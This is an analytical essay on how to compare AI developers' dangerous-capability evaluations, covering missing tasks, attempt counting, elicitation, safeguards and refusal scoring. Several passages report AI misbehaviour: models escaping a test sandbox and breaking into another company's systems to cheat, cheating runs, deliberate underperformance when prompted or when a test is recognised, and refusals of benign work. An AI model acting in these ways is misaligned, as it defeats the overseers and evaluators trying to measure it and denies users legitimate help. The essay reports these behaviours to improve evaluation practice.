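Readers can bound how much missing tasks could change a model's score. Suppose a model scores p on m tasks out of a full set of N. Its score on the full set would be pm/N if it failed every missing task and (pm + N − m)/N if it solved them all. These bounds differ by (N − m)/N, the share of tasks that the developer left out.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it was given. On the full 40, its score could be anywhere from 35/40, or 87.5%, to 100%. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other scores:

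| Model and test | Tasks run | Published score | Possible score on the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Cybench | 39 of 40 | 56% | 55–57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Cybench | 39 of 40 | 82% | 80–82.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench | 35 of 40 | 100% | 87.5–100% |
| o3 (helpful-only), SWE-bench Verified | 477 of 500 | 71% | 68–72% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning, CyberGym | 300 of 1,507 | 22% | 4–84% |

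If two models' ranges overlap, the choice of tasks alone could explain the gap between their scores. A model that scored 70% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks might be better or worse than o3. A model that scored 60% would be behind o3 however o3 would have done on the 23 missing tasks, although other differences in testing might still explain that gap.

These are worst-case bounds, and for GPT-5 they are so wide that they don't rule out its matching Mythos Preview's 83%. But if Wang and colleagues chose the 300 tasks at random, GPT-5's score on the full set would very probably be between 18% and 26%. How a tester picks the tasks can therefore matter more than how many it picks.

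Random omission would also narrow the range for Mythos Preview. If there were two Cybench challenges it couldn't solve, the chance that both would be among five omitted at random is (5/40) × (4/39), or about 1.3%. With random omission, its full score would therefore almost certainly be at least 97.5%. But infrastructure problems don't affect challenges at random. A challenge that needs several connected machines or unusual software is harder to set up and may well be harder to solve, so the cautious choice for exclusions of this kind is to use the full range.

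### Exclusions made before and after testing

A developer that removes tasks after seeing the results can raise or lower the score. For example, a model that solves 20 of 40 challenges scores 50%. Dropping five challenges it solved would lower the score to 43%, while dropping five it failed would raise it to 57%. In both cases the developer could truthfully report a result on 35 challenges.

Fixing the list of tasks before testing prevents this, since nobody yet knows which ones the new model will solve. A developer could still bias the list by choosing tasks on which its previous model did badly, expecting the new one to struggle with them too. Some late exclusions are also legitimate, because a fault in a task may become apparent only when a model tries it. Anthropic, for example, found its Cybench grading errors after it had published scores.

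To tell the two kinds apart, a reader would need a list, dated before the test began, that names each missing task and gives the reason for leaving it out. A developer that doesn't want to publish its plans in advance could give the list to an outside evaluator. The best evidence for removing a task later is a failure unrelated to the model. Testers can run a known correct solution on the developer's system, and if that also fails, the task is broken there. The developer should then remove the task for every model in the comparison and report the scores with and without it.

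Neither company published that much. OpenAI used a fixed list of 477, which makes it unlikely that the company tailored the exclusions to o3. Anthropic's totals changed, so the same reasoning doesn't apply, but the exclusions can't have made Mythos Preview look safer on Cybench because it got the highest possible score. The earlier Claude models' lower scores are less certain, but only one to three challenges were missing, which could have changed the scores by only a few points.

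If developers published results for each task, readers could answer most of these questions. For example, if one developer ran 35 challenges and another ran 39, a reader could recalculate both scores using only the challenges that both ran.

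## Putting scores on the same number of attempts and the same marking rule

Two models' scores on the same test in the same format are not comparable if one is an average success rate and the other counts tasks solved at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security company Irregular, gives average success rates on ten long hacking tasks of 59% for Astra and 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra solved nine of the ten tasks at least once and Sol solved six. A reader who compared Astra's 59% average with Sol's six out of ten would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had made no progress.

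### Ways of counting several attempts

The most common measures are pass@1, the success rate with one attempt, and pass@k, the success rate with k attempts. In best-of-k scoring, the model also makes k attempts, but one is chosen before the tester marks it, for example by the model itself, a second model or a simple rule. Majority voting takes the most common of k answers, so it suits questions with short answers that can match exactly.

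These measures can give very different results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early OpenAI coding model 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest probability, the score was 44.5%. Pass@k is the score best-of-k would give if the best attempt were always chosen, and most of the gain here depended on choosing that well.

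A hacker can usually tell easily whether an attack worked, so pass@k is a fair measure of what a patient hacker could get from a model. A novice who receives ten different answers to a virology question can't easily tell which is right, so pass@1 or a majority vote is closer to the help that person would get.

Another argument for pass@k doesn't depend on a chooser. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected that developers could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, agrees with this reasoning and criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for later allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks.

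Majority voting can lower a score as well as raise it. If a model always gives either the right answer or the same wrong one, a vote over 32 answers raises its accuracy from 60% to about 87%, but lowers it from 40% to about 13%. In the 40% case, pass@32 would be almost 100%.

The size of the effect also varies between tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives scores for xAI's Grok 3 with and without a vote over 64 answers. Voting raised Grok's score from 80% to 85% on a science exam and from 77% to 93% on a mathematics competition.

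Labels don't always show which method a developer used. The Grok votes appear in rows called "multiple attempts", next to a Claude score that Anthropic produced with its internal method of scoring attempts. On Google DeepMind's *Enhanced reasoning*, a results page for a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same label means best-of-k, where the system may choose among candidate answers. A reader could easily mistake this for pass@k.

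### Calculating pass@k

A tester could measure pass@5 by running a model five times on each task and recording whether any run worked, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues recommend running the model more than k times. If it makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success. The tester averages the estimates over all tasks to get the published score.

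For example, if a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 56 of them contain no success. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Treating 2 in 10 as the model's exact success rate gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The difference almost disappears with many runs. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model succeeds in 50 of 200 runs, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 94.8%, compared with 94.4% from the shortcut.

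The best temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, also depends on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, since varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A developer that tunes its model for pass@1 and then calculates pass@k from the same runs will probably understate pass@k.

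### Why published averages can't be converted

The formula requires the number of successes on each task, but developers usually publish only the average. Suppose a model's pass@1 is 15%. If it has a 15% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@12 is 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%. If it always solves the same 15% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@12 is still 15%. Readers need the results for each task to tell which case is closer to the truth.

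If attempts are independent, an average pass@1 of p still limits pass@k to between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. The two cases above are the ends of that range.

Results from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, show how differently two models can behave within these limits. The online article *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, gives the single-attempt scores, and OpenAI gives the scores for four attempts.

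| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Highest possible pass@4, given pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

Three more attempts eliminated 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's. Using either model's results to correct for the number of attempts would therefore give a badly wrong score for the other, even though the same company ran both on the same test.

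### Google DeepMind's recalculated score

In 2025 Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability was RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. Google's card, updated in May 2025, gives 0.73 and says the company recalculated the result using METR's methodology.

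A change this large is possible when a model's runs vary a lot. A model that scores 0 on four runs and 0.75 on a fifth has an average of 0.15 but a best-of-five score of 0.75. Both numbers are accurate, but the higher one is more relevant to AI research, where people can often try several solutions, measure the results and keep the best.

Google corrected the chart and the summary table but left older text in place, including a statement that Gemini achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Google also kept the argument that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research much because of its "poor median performance" on RE-Bench. The median run may well have been poor, but Google should have explained why much better results over several attempts didn't weaken that argument.

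Google's correction made its own model look more capable, so it is hardly evidence that the company was trying to look safe. But comparing the original 0.15 with another developer's best-of-several score would have shown a large gap, mostly because the two scores were counted differently.

### What the developers' cards use

A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges and Anthropic allowed 30. By the same reasoning as before, a score of 60% with 12 attempts could correspond to anything from 60% to 90% with 30. OpenAI took the majority vote of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions and often allowed one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic allowed five attempts at long-form virology questions.

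Google reported the average of 100 runs on its biology tests, with the answer options in a different order each time. OpenAI's virology score was presumably a vote rather than an average. The two companies' virology scores otherwise seemed the easiest pair to compare, because both used the same single-choice format.

The September 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic use these rules:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
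|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Partial credit, combined over five attempts | Nearest equivalent combines three attempts |
| ExploitGym | All or nothing, with a limit on the amount of text | Limit of two or six hours |
| SRE-Bench | All or nothing, pass@1 and pass@4 | Not reported |
| VCT | All or nothing on each question, probably averaged over several runs | Number of runs not checked |

The entry for OpenAI's virology score is an inference. OpenAI reports 55.78% on 322 questions, which equals 179.6 correct answers. A single run or a majority vote would normally produce a whole number, so the company probably averaged several runs.

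These rules may have changed in the card OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 in November. We have not checked the newest cards from Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers on this point.

A single run can also contain several tries. In OpenAI's revised MLE-bench, the model may submit up to three solutions, see how each scores on the test data and improve the next one. A pass@1 score from that setup is not comparable with one from a test that gives no feedback.

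### Partial credit, graders and time limits

ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker wants. OpenAI counts a capability if the model demonstrated it in any of five attempts, and gives full credit if any attempt reached the final stage. If a model demonstrates capabilities 1 to 4 in one attempt and 1, 2, 5 and 6 in another, it gets 6/16 for that flaw, although each attempt alone would earn only 4/16. The same model would get zero for that flaw on ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress.

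A partial-credit average can also hide how dangerous a model is. A model could score 50% by fully exploiting half the flaws or by getting halfway through all of them, but it could carry out an attack only in the first case.

Results for each task let readers apply a stricter marking rule afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench, and the published results include the share of steps each model solved in every challenge. On one cryptography challenge, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.5 and Claude 3 Opus 0. A reader who wants to count only complete solutions can change all three scores to zero.

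Software can check a multiple-choice answer or a captured flag, but written answers need a person or another model to mark them. Even a small rate of wrongly accepted answers can inflate the score when the model gets many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, a model that can't solve anything will score 2% on pass@1 and 45% on pass@30.

Grading errors can also make scores too low. OpenAI found mistakes in SEC-bench Pro's public grader that limited how high a model could score, so another developer that used the original grader might get a lower score for equally good work.

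Developers sometimes use their own models as graders. Google had Gemini mark the answers on an image-understanding test that Gemini was taking. A model might favour answers that resemble its own, so a developer that uses its own model should also have people mark a sample of the answers and report how often their marks agreed with the model's.

Time limits can turn a success into a failure. In a test supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working attack on a web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official version. With a limit of six hours per attempt, it would have scored zero on that target.

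### Runs in which the model cheated

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained test solutions that helped them cheat. A tester who marked those runs as failures would lower the models' hacking scores, even though the models had just carried out a real attack.

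The rule for marking cheating can change a score substantially. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds without cheating 40 times, cheats 20 times and fails 40 times. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the tester excludes the runs in which the model cheated.

OpenAI's September card applies different marking rules to different tests. On its shortened PostTrainBench, an AI judge looks for cheating, such as training on the test's own questions, and gives those runs zero. On ExploitGym, a judge rejects any attack that didn't use the intended flaw. ExploitBench is more lenient. In one ExploitBench run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one from 2024 and used that to take control. OpenAI cited this run as an example of suspected contamination.

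It's debatable whether that run was cheating. It provides little evidence about Astra's ability to exploit the flaw it was given, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Developers could satisfy readers on either side by publishing the score with and without such runs and describing what the model did.

Undetected cheating does the most damage to scores based on the best of several runs, because one run can determine the result. Google was right to check how the best run on RE-Bench got its score. It also used AI to look for obvious cheating in its tests and found none.

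### Which scores a reader can reconcile

Most conversions work in only one direction, because a reader can discard extra attempts, time or detail from one developer's results but can't add them to another's.

| Scores to compare | Can they be reconciled? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 and pass@k | Yes; averages alone give only a range | Successes and attempts on each task, with at least k attempts |
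| Pass@12 and pass@30 | Yes, by converting the second to pass@12 | Successes on each task from the developer that made 30 attempts |
| Pass@1 and a majority vote | Yes | Every individual answer behind the vote |
| Pass@k and best-of-k | Yes, if both used the same k | The result of every attempt in the best-of-k run, including those not chosen |
| Partial credit combined over five attempts and over three | Yes, by using three of the five | The capabilities demonstrated in each attempt |
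| Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking | Only by converting to all-or-nothing | Which parts of each task the model completed |
| Scores from different graders | Yes, by marking both sets again | The models' full answers, or their working files |
| Two-hour and six-hour limits | Roughly, by counting only successes within two hours; a model may work differently if it knows it has longer | The time of each success |
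| A time limit and a limit on text | Only if one set of runs meets both limits | The time and amount of text used in each run |
| Different rules on cheating | Yes, if both developers looked for it equally carefully | The number of cheating runs on each task and how the developer scored them |

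## Comparing how hard each developer tried to draw out its model's ability

A model's score depends partly on how much help the tester gave it. With better tools or more time, the same model might have done better, so a score is roughly a minimum for what the model can do, not a maximum. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI said it ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities," but in its September card for GPT-6 Astra, it called such results "a lower bound on potential capabilities." The September wording is more accurate, because a model at maximum effort might still do better with a different scaffold or extra training.

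Two developers can publish different scores for equally able models because one tried harder to draw out its model's ability, even if both ask the same questions, allow the same number of attempts and mark the answers the same way.

### How each setting works

The table lists the main settings. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a snapshot is a version of the model saved during training.

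| Setting | On a hacking task | On a biology question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model that it has permission to attack, how to submit the flag and not to stop early | Asks for reasoning before the answer and fixes the answer's format |
| Scaffold | Runs the model's commands, returns the errors and keeps notes during long attempts | Does little beyond passing on the image and collecting the answer |
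| Tools | A debugger, for example, shows what the target program is doing in memory | Software for analysing DNA or proteins helps with data, but much less with a failed experiment |
| Web access | The model may find a published attack on the same flaw | The model may find the protocol or a paper that explains the problem |
| Reasoning effort | Allows more planning between commands | Allows more checking of each possible answer |
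| Token and time budget | A low limit cuts off attempts that would have succeeded | Rarely matters for one question, but can matter for a long design task |
| Fine-tuning | Practice on similar challenges teaches common methods of attack | Training on virology papers or solved problems adds knowledge |
| Model snapshot | An early snapshot may handle tools badly | An early snapshot may know as much but answer less reliably |

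Most of these settings matter more in hacking because the tasks are longer. Suppose a challenge takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will then complete the whole challenge 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the scaffold shows the model its errors and lets it retry each failed step once, the same model's success rate rises to 99.75% per step and 95% on the whole challenge. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that has misunderstood a flaw will often get the retry wrong too. A virology question takes one answer and gives no error message, so the same scaffold would add nothing.

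### The re-test of Meta's early cyber tests

Meta once treated low scores on its own cyber tests as grounds for ruling out dangerous hacking ability. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%, according to Stein-Perlman in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. If better elicitation alone can produce that rise, the 5% mostly reflected Meta's set-up.

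Stein-Perlman agrees with Meta that the model wasn't dangerous, but argues that Meta's tests couldn't have shown this. Stein-Perlman describes the review's examples as cherry-picked and doesn't separate the effects of prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The case therefore shows how far off a developer's score can be, but not how large the error usually is.

### Other measured effects

In a less extreme example, on part of METR's RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model on the same problems. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's run, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman complains that Anthropic didn't explain why, and assumes that its elicitation was weaker. That is plausible, though differences in scoring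 or time limits could have contributed.

Reasoning effort is easier to study because a tester can change it and leave everything else alone. GPT-5's success rate on CyberGym nearly tripled with extended reasoning, but that compares some extended reasoning with none. The gains from turning up a model that already reasons are usually smaller. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives results at two levels for four tests of coding and engineering:

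| Test | High effort | Extra-high effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADBench (3D design) | 87.8% | 88.4% | 0.6 |
| CursorBench (everyday coding) | 69.9% | 70.8% | 0.9 |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 65.9% | 67.0% | 1.1 |
| EEBench (circuit design) | 53.0% | 60.0% | 7.0 |

xAI ran its hacking and biology tests only at high effort. On CyberGym, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, compared with 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. That gap of 3.9 points is larger than three of the gains in the table and smaller than the fourth, so readers can't tell whether extra effort would have closed it. xAI also used high effort for most of its commercial tests, so the choice doesn't suggest that it held back on the dangerous ones.

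More effort can't raise a model's score when a test is too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. Claude Mythos Preview got its perfect score on Cybench with extended thinking switched off, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 card. The model did have a tool for reasoning between steps. Anthropic used the same settings for the model's 83% on CyberGym, where more thinking could still have raised the score.

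Developers often change other things when they give a model a bigger budget, which makes the budget's effect hard to isolate. In one Anthropic test, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and designs new sequences. The standard version allows two hours and one million tokens. A longer version allows 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplies scored reports on eight earlier attempts. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the longer version. But the model could also learn from the earlier reports, so readers can't tell how much the larger budget helped.

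Two companies can test the same skill but give their models different tools and web access. In the AAV virus tests, OpenAI's model could search the web but had only an ordinary processor, while Anthropic's had no internet access but could use a powerful graphics chip for up to 24 hours. Anthropic also ran its test under five conditions, including with and without an existing protein-prediction model, so readers can see how much that tool helped.

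Changes to the set-up seem to matter less for multiple-choice biology. When Anthropic rewrote its VCT software so that it could adjust newer models' reasoning effort, scores changed by only three or four points. A prompt can still lower such scores substantially. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose, their accuracy on 400 WMDP questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A model may also underperform without being told to when it recognises a test.

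The choice of snapshot has had modest effects on scores in the few published comparisons. OpenAI gave some biology tests to both the ordinary Astra and a version without refusal training, and published both sets of scores. The ordinary version scored 0.40 at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, and the version without refusal training scored 0.35. They scored 0.42 and 0.45, respectively, at predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells. Neither version was consistently better.

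Developers disclose very little about fine-tuning. OpenAI lists it among the methods that might bring out more ability than its tests found, but doesn't estimate how much more. The size of that gain matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can fine-tune those without the developer's permission.

### What the developers disclose

The newest cards examined here for OpenAI and Anthropic date from September 2026, and xAI's dates from August. Anthropic's column covers its biology tests.

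| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Describes the task and materials, not the full wording | Describes the task and materials, not the full wording | Not given |
| Scaffold | Codex, its coding agent, for tests supervised by experts | A container with scientific software for the RNA and AAV tests | Grok Build, its coding agent, for most hacking tests; not given for the VCT |
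| Tools | Listed for many of the longer tasks | Listed for the RNA and AAV tests | On for one computational biology test; not given for the VCT |
| Web access | On for AAV and expert-supervised tests; off for ExploitGym | Off for AAV | Not given |
| Reasoning effort | "Ultra" for expert-supervised tests; more than one level on ExploitBench | Not given for the VCT | High |
| Token and time budget | ExploitGym scores plotted against tokens; five hours for PostTrainBench | Two or 24 hours; one or two million tokens | Not given for hacking or biology |
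| Fine-tuning for the test | None described | None described | None described |
| Model snapshot | Notes where it used a version without refusal training | Final version for some tests, an earlier one for others | Final version, with production safeguards off |

Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the VCT, well above Astra's 55.8% and Mythos 5.1's 58%. Grok may be better at virology, but its lead is hard to interpret. None of the three developers mentions in its description of the test whether the model could search the web, and xAI also leaves out the answer format.

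Developers disclosed less in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared seven of them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI named specific tools or identified the version of the model they had tested, and neither reported any fine-tuning for particular tests. The institute found no mention of these details from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests from xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

xAI has changed the most since then. Fortune (2025) reported that July on the company's release of Grok 4 without a published safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no testing but gave no results. In August the company published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which described the model's biology skills as well above those of human experts. A year later, the Grok 4.6 card gave scores on several public tests along with the reasoning effort and some of the scaffolds.

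Google DeepMind had also improved by November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a follow-up to the July table, credits a developer, apparently Google, with describing its set-up for hacking tests, including the ability to run commands and Python code. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. The newest reports from Google DeepMind and Meta both belong under "not checked" for the settings in the table above, and the 2025 entries are too old to stand in for them.

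### Matched settings and best-effort settings

A tester can compare models under matched settings, where every model gets the same scaffold, tools and limits, or under best-effort settings, where each model gets whatever set-up brings out its highest score.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) is a largely matched comparison. Models have to trigger flaws in real software without a description of the bug, and repair other flaws. This is a uniform run, because Vals AI tests several developers' models under the same stated settings and in the same public scaffold, mini-swe-agent. When Vals AI cut off internet access during the tasks and tightened the grading, it reran the models and warned that the new scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

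Even in a uniform run, the tester has to decide what to hold equal. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% on CyberBench and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5%. They cost about the same per task, at $1.34 and $1.25, but Sol used 3.5 million tokens and Haiku used 19.5 million. A five-million-token limit would probably have lowered Haiku's score sharply and barely changed Sol's, while a $2 limit would have affected them about equally. Attackers care more about money and time than about tokens, so a cost limit is usually more realistic.

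Giving every model the same settings can also favor one of them, because a model that has had a lot of practice in one company's scaffold may do worse in another. On a private xAI test of improvements to the company's own software, all the models apparently had to use xAI's scaffold, Grok Build, and Grok 4.6 came first with 46.9% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 44.1%. On EEBench, each rival used its own developer's scaffold, and Claude Opus 5 narrowly beat Grok. The scaffold may not explain the different results, since these are different tests, but a scaffold made by one of the competitors is a poor choice for a neutral comparison.

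OpenAI's expert-supervised hacking tests came closer to a best effort. Astra worked at the "Ultra" reasoning level with web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents that handle parts of a task in parallel). The experts weren't allowed to offer ideas, so a skilled attacker working with Astra could achieve more than these tests showed.

The weakness of best-effort settings is that they depend on the tester's skill and determination. A developer that stops after one mediocre scaffold can still call the result its best effort. Even a determined developer may fall short, since getting the most scientific help out of a model is, according to Anthropic, "a challenging and error-prone process, even for expert researchers." A developer may also have a stronger set-up than the one behind its published score. For its revised MLE-bench, OpenAI produced strong reference solutions using a special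 scaffold and extra computing power, then used these as the standard for scoring solutions made without that scaffold.

Matched settings show which model does more with the same help, which a reader needs to know when one developer's scores look suspiciously low. Best-effort settings matter more for deciding on safeguards, because they come closer to showing what a determined attacker could get from a model. A developer whose model is far below a threshold can reasonably save money with a simple set-up, provided better elicitation could not raise the model's score to the threshold. The Meta re-test shows how easily a developer can misjudge this.

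A report can give both scores because the matched run is often cheap. At Vals AI's prices, one pass through CyberBench's 116 tasks costs about $155 for GPT-6 Sol and just under $1,000 for the most expensive model on the list. The pair of scores also reveals more than either one alone, as in this invented example on a test the size of CyberGym:

| Developer | Matched settings | Developer's best effort |
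|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 42% |

C's score is eight points lower than its model's score with a standard set-up, and on 1,507 tasks that gap is too large to be chance. C could have used the standard set-up itself, so its best effort should have scored at least as high. Either C tested its model badly or it chose settings that kept the score down.

The difference between A and B is harder to interpret, because B may have tried less hard or its model may have had less hidden ability to draw out. The most direct check is to run B's model with A's methods. If its score rises to nearly 70%, B failed to draw out some of its model's ability. If it stays near 55%, B's effort was probably adequate, although A's methods may suit A's model better.

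## Separating what a model can do from what it refuses to do

Good tools and generous limits don't raise a model's score if it refuses to answer. In an extreme case from mid-2026, SecureBio tested two variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and the task was to get a sequence past that screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the variant meant for release refused outright, while a variant without safeguards scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have given the release variant a score of zero.

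### Three versions of one model

Safeguards usually come in two layers. Training teaches the model to refuse, and separate filters, called classifiers, block requests or responses that look dangerous. A helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", has neither layer. A safety-trained version without the filters can still refuse, and the product has both layers. The helpful-only score is the best guide to what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards, and the product's score shows what someone could get without trying to defeat them.

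How much the variant matters depends on the test. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on evading DNA screening, the helpful-only variant refused nothing, the first variant with its filters off refused about 2% of requests, and the variants with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the 2% refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with its filters off. On the VCT, four variants of the model scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered.

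Some versions fall between these three, such as the wider-access version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI used for its charts. Another is Claude Mythos 5.1 with what Anthropic calls "more permissive safeguards", which means some safeguards were still on. Testers can prevent confusion by stating in one sentence which safeguards were on. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute switched the cyber safeguards off, so its results don't describe the models in public use.

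A product's score can combine the results of two models, because Claude Fable's filters pass some requests to an older model. If the filters send 30% of a test's questions to the older model, which gets 40% of them right, and the newer model gets 60% of the rest right, the product scores 54%. A tester who looks only for refusals may find nothing to correct.

The product can also change while the model stays the same, so a product score needs a date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept those on virology and toxicology.

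Safeguards can lower scores on harmless tests too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) says Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that several models refused benign work such as designing cancer vaccines, but saw no mistaken refusals from Grok 4.6. Comparing products on general biology would therefore favour Grok even if the underlying models were equally good.

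### Three ways to mark a refusal

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions. It refuses 70 of them, or 35%, and gets 91 of the other 130 right. The tester can mark the refusals in three ways:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 91/200 | 45.5% |
| Left out | 91/130 | 70% |
| Marked right | (91 + 70)/200 | 80.5% |

The middle figure is the refusal-corrected score. The other two are the lowest and highest scores the model could have gotten if it had answered every question. A model that refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share s of the rest right would score between s(1 − r) and s(1 − r) + r if it answered them all, so the range is as wide as the refusal rate.

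The corrected score equals the true score only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. If the refused questions were harder and it would have got 40% of them right, its true score is 59.5%, compared with 77% if they were easier and it would have got 90% right.

In biology, the questions a model refuses because they sound most dangerous may also require the rarest knowledge, which would make the corrected score too high. But a model may also refuse a routine question because it names a notorious virus, and such refusals would make the score too low.

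Suppose a rival model answers every question and scores 65%. It is 19.5 points ahead if refusals count as wrong and five points behind if the tester excludes them. The two models would tie if the first could correctly answer 39 (56%) of the 70 questions it refused. A reader who knows which questions those were can judge whether that is likely, for instance by checking how the rival did on them.

### SecureBio's April 2026 test

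The same problem arose when SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off. One of the tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, asks about laboratory work on viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, including poxviruses and certain coronaviruses. The checkpoint scored 64.7% and refused only 0.1% of the time, so how refusals were marked made almost no difference to its score.

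After correction, only two models scored higher than the checkpoint: Claude Opus 4, which had refused over 90% of the test, and GPT-5.4, which had refused 35%. Opus 4's true score could lie anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide, so its place above the checkpoint means very little. GPT-5.4's lead is more informative but still uncertain. Because the checkpoint answered nearly everything, SecureBio could use its results to see whether the questions GPT-5.4 refused were unusually hard. To warn readers about refusals, SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign for those that refused more than 90%.

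On World Class Biology, another of SecureBio's tests, the order of the models depends on how refusals are marked. GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2%, ahead of the checkpoint's 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and marking those wrong would lower its score to about 48%. The checkpoint refused 4.9%, so its score would stay above 50%.

Some refusals contained much of the answer. In a set of protein-design tasks, the checkpoint was asked to recommend a design tool for a potentially harmful purpose. It declined, then listed several correct tools as general information and pointed out one that would suit harmless work. In other runs it said it was refusing but kept using its tools, sometimes until it finished the task. On one of the nine tasks, every run included a refusal, but the model still earned points.

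SecureBio's corrected scores leave out any run with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to solve the task. That rule works when a refusal ends the attempt, but it discards evidence of ability when the model solves the task anyway. A tester could instead score everything the model produced and report separately how often it refused. Points earned after a refusal would raise the bottom of the range.

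### OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores

OpenAI uses a similar name for a different rule. Its "refusal-adjusted" scores count refusals as correct answers, so they give the top of the range. The GPT-6 Astra card published these next to the ordinary scores for all four tests of the High biology threshold. If every refusal earned nothing in the ordinary score, the difference between the two is the refusal rate, and a reader can work out the score with refusals left out:

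| Test | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals left out (calculated) | Refusals marked right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

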